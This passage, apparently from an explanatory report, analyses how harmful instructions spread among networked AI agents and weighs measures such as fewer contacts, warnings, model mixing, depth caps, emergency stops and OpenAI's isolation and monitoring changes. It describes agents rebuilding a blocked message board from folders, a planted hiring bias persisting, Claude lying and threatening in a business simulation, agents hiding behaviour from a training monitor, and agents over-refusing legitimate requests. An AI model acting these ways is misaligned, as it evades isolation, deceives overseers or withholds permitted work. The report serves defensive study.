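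If each agent contacts five others (b = 5) and each contact has a 0.3 chance of passing on the instruction (p = 0.3), each agent spreads it to an average of R = bp = 1.5 others, and the cascade can keep growing. If a warning halves p to 0.15, R falls to 0.75 and the expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents. Halving the number of contacts would have the same effect. Weaker measures can also be enough in combination. Cutting p by a quarter leaves R at 1.13, still above the threshold of 1, but also cutting b by a quarter lowers it to 0.84.

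| Measure | Effect | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, message limits, sparse networks | Lower b | Agents can't pool evidence or share work |
| Warnings, source checks, varied or resistant models | Lower p | Agents reject true or useful messages |
| Depth caps, emergency stops | End the chain | Legitimate work stops too |

### Fewer contacts

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) tested network layout with six instances of Grok 4.3. The agents answered 36 made-up questions, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers planted the wrong answer in one agent, which passed it to its neighbours with a stated reliability of 80%.

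| Contacts per agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that the first agent convinced | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Share of contacted neighbours that accepted | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of the other five agents convinced in the end (12 questions) | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The values in the first row equal b × p exactly. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equally reliable. Only two of the six private sources were less reliable than the planted claim, so a third of the agents accepted it. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how readily agents accept a planted claim when nobody gives them reliability figures. The values in the last row stop rising because, once each agent has four contacts, the claim already reaches every agent that would accept it.

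Cutting links can also make agents less accurate, because they use those links to correct one another. Niu and colleagues calculated this trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time on their own and adopt the majority answer among themselves and their neighbours. If their errors are independent, each agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to its mistake 0.12 times on average, and an exposed agent accepts it with probability 1/3, each neighbour adds 0.04 to R, the average number of agents that one mistaken agent misleads. R then reaches the threshold of 1 at 25 neighbours, so having 16 to 24 neighbours keeps R below 1 and agents at least 90% accurate. If agents accept mistakes with probability 2/3, R is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, and no network meets both conditions.

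Copies of one model make many of the same errors, so extra neighbours would improve accuracy less than this calculation suggests.

Limiting messages can work where limiting links does not. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, adding contacts divides those messages among more recipients, and R stays the same. On a shared board, however, one post can reach every reader, so the software would have to limit readers as well as posts.

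Keeping agents separate can also cause harm that communication would have prevented. In August 2026 Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A forum where the agents could agree on rules might have helped, but it would also have given a harmful instruction a way to reach all of them.

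A harmful instruction may still spread through other channels when one is closed. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that auditing the notes that agents stored roughly halved the spread of a harmful goal to later agents. Removing the memory tool reduced the spread further but did not eliminate it, because agents used ordinary files instead.

### Warnings and source checks

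In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a one-paragraph warning in an agent's standing instructions almost completely stopped ideas from spreading. The warning described "mind viruses" as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It still worked when the researchers evolved new versions of the ideas specifically against warned agents. In many conversations, the warned agent persuaded the other agent to delete the idea from its instructions.

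Other changes to the instructions helped less. Giving an agent a detailed personality, such as a pirate or a Zen master, did not protect it. Telling agents they were on a social network made them noticeably more suspicious of messages.

A warning is easy to add, so these results are a good reason to use one. But the warning described the same kind of attack the researchers then tried, and they did not combine their ideas with established methods for breaking models' safety rules. Orchestrators routinely ask agents to save an instruction and pass it on, so a developer would also need to know how often a warned agent refuses a legitimate request of this kind.

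Software can also check individual claims as they spread and adjust how much agents trust one another. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested such a system. In a group running several different models, it reduced R from 1.08 to 0.81 and the rate of false statements from 11.8% to 7.2%. The drop in R crosses the threshold of 1. In the simple model, a cascade with R = 0.81 reaches about five agents on average, while one with R = 1.08 can grow until no agents are left to reach.

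Checking where a message came from is easier than checking whether it is true. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes between who made a claim, whether someone with the right authority endorsed it, and whether it is correct. The airline's agent C could send B a signed and authorised message that all Thursday flights are full, and still be wrong because it had read yesterday's data.

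### Does it help to mix different models?

If an instruction works on only one model, agents running another model will block it. Suppose every agent accepts the instruction with probability p = 0.3 and contacts five others, so R is 1.5. If half of the agents instead run a model that never accepts it, the average p falls to 0.15 and R falls to 0.75. If the second model has the same weakness, mixing the two doesn't reduce R.

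*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different companies often share weaknesses. In one experiment, four agents scored job applicants over five rounds and read one another's assessments. The researchers made 40 versions of each of 200 applications, varying only the applicant's apparent gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, they instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the instruction was removed. It still spread when each agent used a different model.

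A similar pattern appeared when several agents reviewed computer code. The reviews reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round in the code that reviewers considered ready to use. Mixing models did not prevent this either. The experiments used models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron and Kimi, and every agent received the others' views each round, so the results might differ with other models or if each agent saw fewer of the others' views.

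Other studies disagree about how much a mix helps:

| Study | What it measured | Result of mixing |
|---|---|---|
| *Contagion Networks* (2026) | Spread of preferences among agents that judge answers | Preferences cascaded across three model families, but not along chains of one model |
| *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) | Variety of what agents wrote late in a run | The mixed group scored 0.25, and groups of one model scored 0.22 to 0.41 |
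| *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) | Variety of ideas | Mixed groups produced more varied ideas, including where some agents had authority over others |

The first result casts the most doubt on mixing models as a way to stop a cascade, but it comes from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, and each model also had a different prompt. The other two results concern the variety of ideas, and a group can produce varied ideas while still accepting the same false instruction.

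Choosing resistant models seems safer than choosing varied ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues found both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, although Gemini was less so when its standing instructions were nearly empty. A developer could put such a model where many messages pass through, because it would block more harmful instructions there than at the edge of the network.

Several reviewers may also protect no better than one. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes groups of agents that read one another's output and became more extreme, including 53 runs in which every agent that took a position ended up on the same side. The remedy is to use different models if reviewers agree because they run on the same one, or to collect all the verdicts before sharing any if they agree because they read each other's opinions.

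### Why more suspicion is not always better

Anthropic's August 2026 tests included one that rewards agents for doubting a source and one that rewards them for believing one.

In the first test, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted programs, called scouts, that each reported part of the truth, such as how fast a route was. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts covered some of the same facts, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports.

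Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One trusted every report and averaged them, and the other ignored a scout as soon as contradictions with two others showed that it was the liar. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

Three of the listener's four sources were honest and could see some of the same things, an advantage that real agents may lack. Comparing sources would not have helped the OpenAI agents that believed in an automated scorer, because nearly all their peers shared the mistake.

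The second test was the group decision described earlier, in which four agents could choose correctly only if they gave enough weight to facts that only one member knew. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions per model, each ending in a vote. If a majority means at least three votes, four agents voting at random would choose the right option 31% of the time. Every model except Mythos 5 scored between 17% and 36%, so for most of them the discussion helped little or not at all.

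If agents believed only what a second agent confirmed, they would expose the liar in the first test, but in the second they would ignore the one agent with the decisive fact. Making an agent half as likely to accept any unconfirmed claim halves both the liar's and the honest member's chances of being believed. Anthropic concludes that making agents uniformly more trusting or more skeptical fixes one problem by making the other worse.

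Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can get better at telling good claims from bad ones without becoming more suspicious in general. People also have institutions that help them judge claims. Anthropic's example is courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember what they said before.

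A developer can build a modest version of such an institution. The software could require an agent that contradicts the group to show its evidence, and require the others to answer that evidence before voting. An honest agent could then simply share a document that a liar would have to forge. This would not help when nobody else can check the decisive fact.

### Cutting a chain that has already formed

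A depth cap is most useful when other measures have failed. With R = 1.5, a cap of three hops limits the expected total to 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4 = 8.1 agents. Without a cap, the cascade could grow until it ran out of agents. With R = 0.75, the same cap only reduces the expected total from 4 to 2.7. The cap works only if software counts every hop, which the limits in commercial tools don't do.

An emergency stop has to reach almost every affected agent at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that otherwise the idea can spread again from the agents it missed. Suppose a company resets 80 of 100 convinced agents, and the other 20 go on spreading the idea with R = 1.5. They convince 30 agents at the next hop, then 45, 68 and, at the fourth hop, 101, which is more than the original 100.

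The stop also has to cover stored text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that shared memory makes a group of agents much harder to return to an earlier state than a single agent. Removing the original source may change little, as in the experiment with job applicants, where the bias remained in the other agents' assessments. To recover, a company therefore needs a switch to turn its agents off and clean copies of their files from before the cascade.

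Stopping every agent interrupts work needlessly if the alarm is false. Stopping only the agents that share a task, model or folder would interrupt less work, but it requires records that show which agents those are.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tried to reduce contact between agents, make them less willing to follow strangers and stop them sooner. On August 26, some of the changes were in force and others were still promises:

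| Area | In force | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk test runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service | Replacing or restricting shared services that agents could use as a way out |
| Training | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Exercises in distrusting unauthorised instructions and resisting persuasive peers |
| Monitoring | Monitors read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests with tools | Covering every use of a model with tools |
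| Response | Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't rule it out within 30 minutes | Stopping tests automatically if staff don't respond |

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 26. The company described the setback to its research as significant.

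The plans for isolation address the weakness that mattered most in July, the store of software packages that all the agents could reach. After the outage early that month, OpenAI removed a shared password from new test runs and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. These fixes left b almost unchanged, because agents soon rebuilt their message board out of folders, which they could create without logging in. Giving each test run its own copy of the store would lower b far more but would cost more to operate.

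In case any one barrier fails, OpenAI is adding a layer of network controls around each agent's virtual machine and an independent layer around the whole computing cluster. It is also developing agents that regularly try to break through these barriers. This is sensible because the July agents combined several small weaknesses, but the testing agents will also need isolation from one another.

There is less evidence about the training. Neither the new delegation rule in the October Model Spec nor GPT-6 Sol's high score for resisting prompt injection shows whether OpenAI's agents have become less willing to accept assignments from unknown peers. A direct test would put new agents on a copy of the July message board, cut off from real systems, and count how many accept an assignment.

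### Should companies restrict large groups of agents?

Anderson doesn't call for a ban, but several of his arguments would support restrictions. He expects groups that escape control to become more ambitious than their members, and he points out that companies rarely test what groups can do. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, he found only one multi-agent test, a simulated business competition, in the documents that companies publish with their models. Tests of single agents can't show how a large group would develop.

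He also argues that Anthropic's search for security flaws understates how much groups help attackers. Working together brought no clear gain per token in that search, but a real attacker gains more from using many agents, because they can act before the defenders respond and can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

The first argument against restrictions is the work that groups of agents have already done, including the 266 flaws found in that search and the computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic predicts that agents that specialise and coordinate will outperform agents that simply search in large numbers. OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It expects attackers to use such groups deliberately and argues that defenders will need to use more AI too. If only careful companies followed a restriction, they could face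 larger groups than they had been able to study.

Much of this dispute is about how agents communicate rather than how many there are. A thousand agents that can't reach one another have b = 0, and they may lose little on work that can be split into separate tasks, such as searching for flaws. A company could therefore keep agents separate by default, allow contact only where the work requires it, and limit how many agents can read the same channel.

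Keeping agents apart would not remove every danger of running large numbers of them. Anderson describes failures that spread from the environment to the agents. If thousands of instances read the same web page or work on the same codebase, one harmful passage can affect all of them without passing from agent to agent, so R would be zero. Addressing this requires checks on the shared material or a cap on how many agents work with it at once.

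### Training for cooperation and training for resistance

A company that wants useful groups of agents has to train them to accept work from one another. Anderson worries that this training makes agents quicker to drop their own task for one a group suggests. The training may also reward very short messages, which save tokens but are harder for people to read and monitor.

Training agents to resist manipulation may have contributed to Claude's lies and threats in the business simulation, and it could make agents keep pursuing their current goal even when a person tries to correct them. A possible compromise is to reward each agent for its own share of a group's success, but this gives agents a reason to exaggerate their contributions or hide their methods from other agents.

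Using another AI model to penalise bad behaviour during training is also only a partial solution. If the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents may learn to do it less visibly or to help one another hide it.

The two aims conflict less if agents learn to cooperate with particular senders instead of with agents in general. OpenAI is moving in this direction by training models to be robust against messages from unverified channels while continuing to train them to use its official collaboration tool. An agent would then do what its orchestrator asks and treat a message from an unknown sender as information at most. That should help against a message board like the one in July, but not against borrowed authority, as when A turned the taxi company's advice into an order to B.

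Companies could measure both sides of this trade-off in one test by giving agents a mix of legitimate assignments, harmful assignments and true warnings from peers with no authority, then reporting how often the agents handled each kind correctly. An agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful assignments and fail on the other two.
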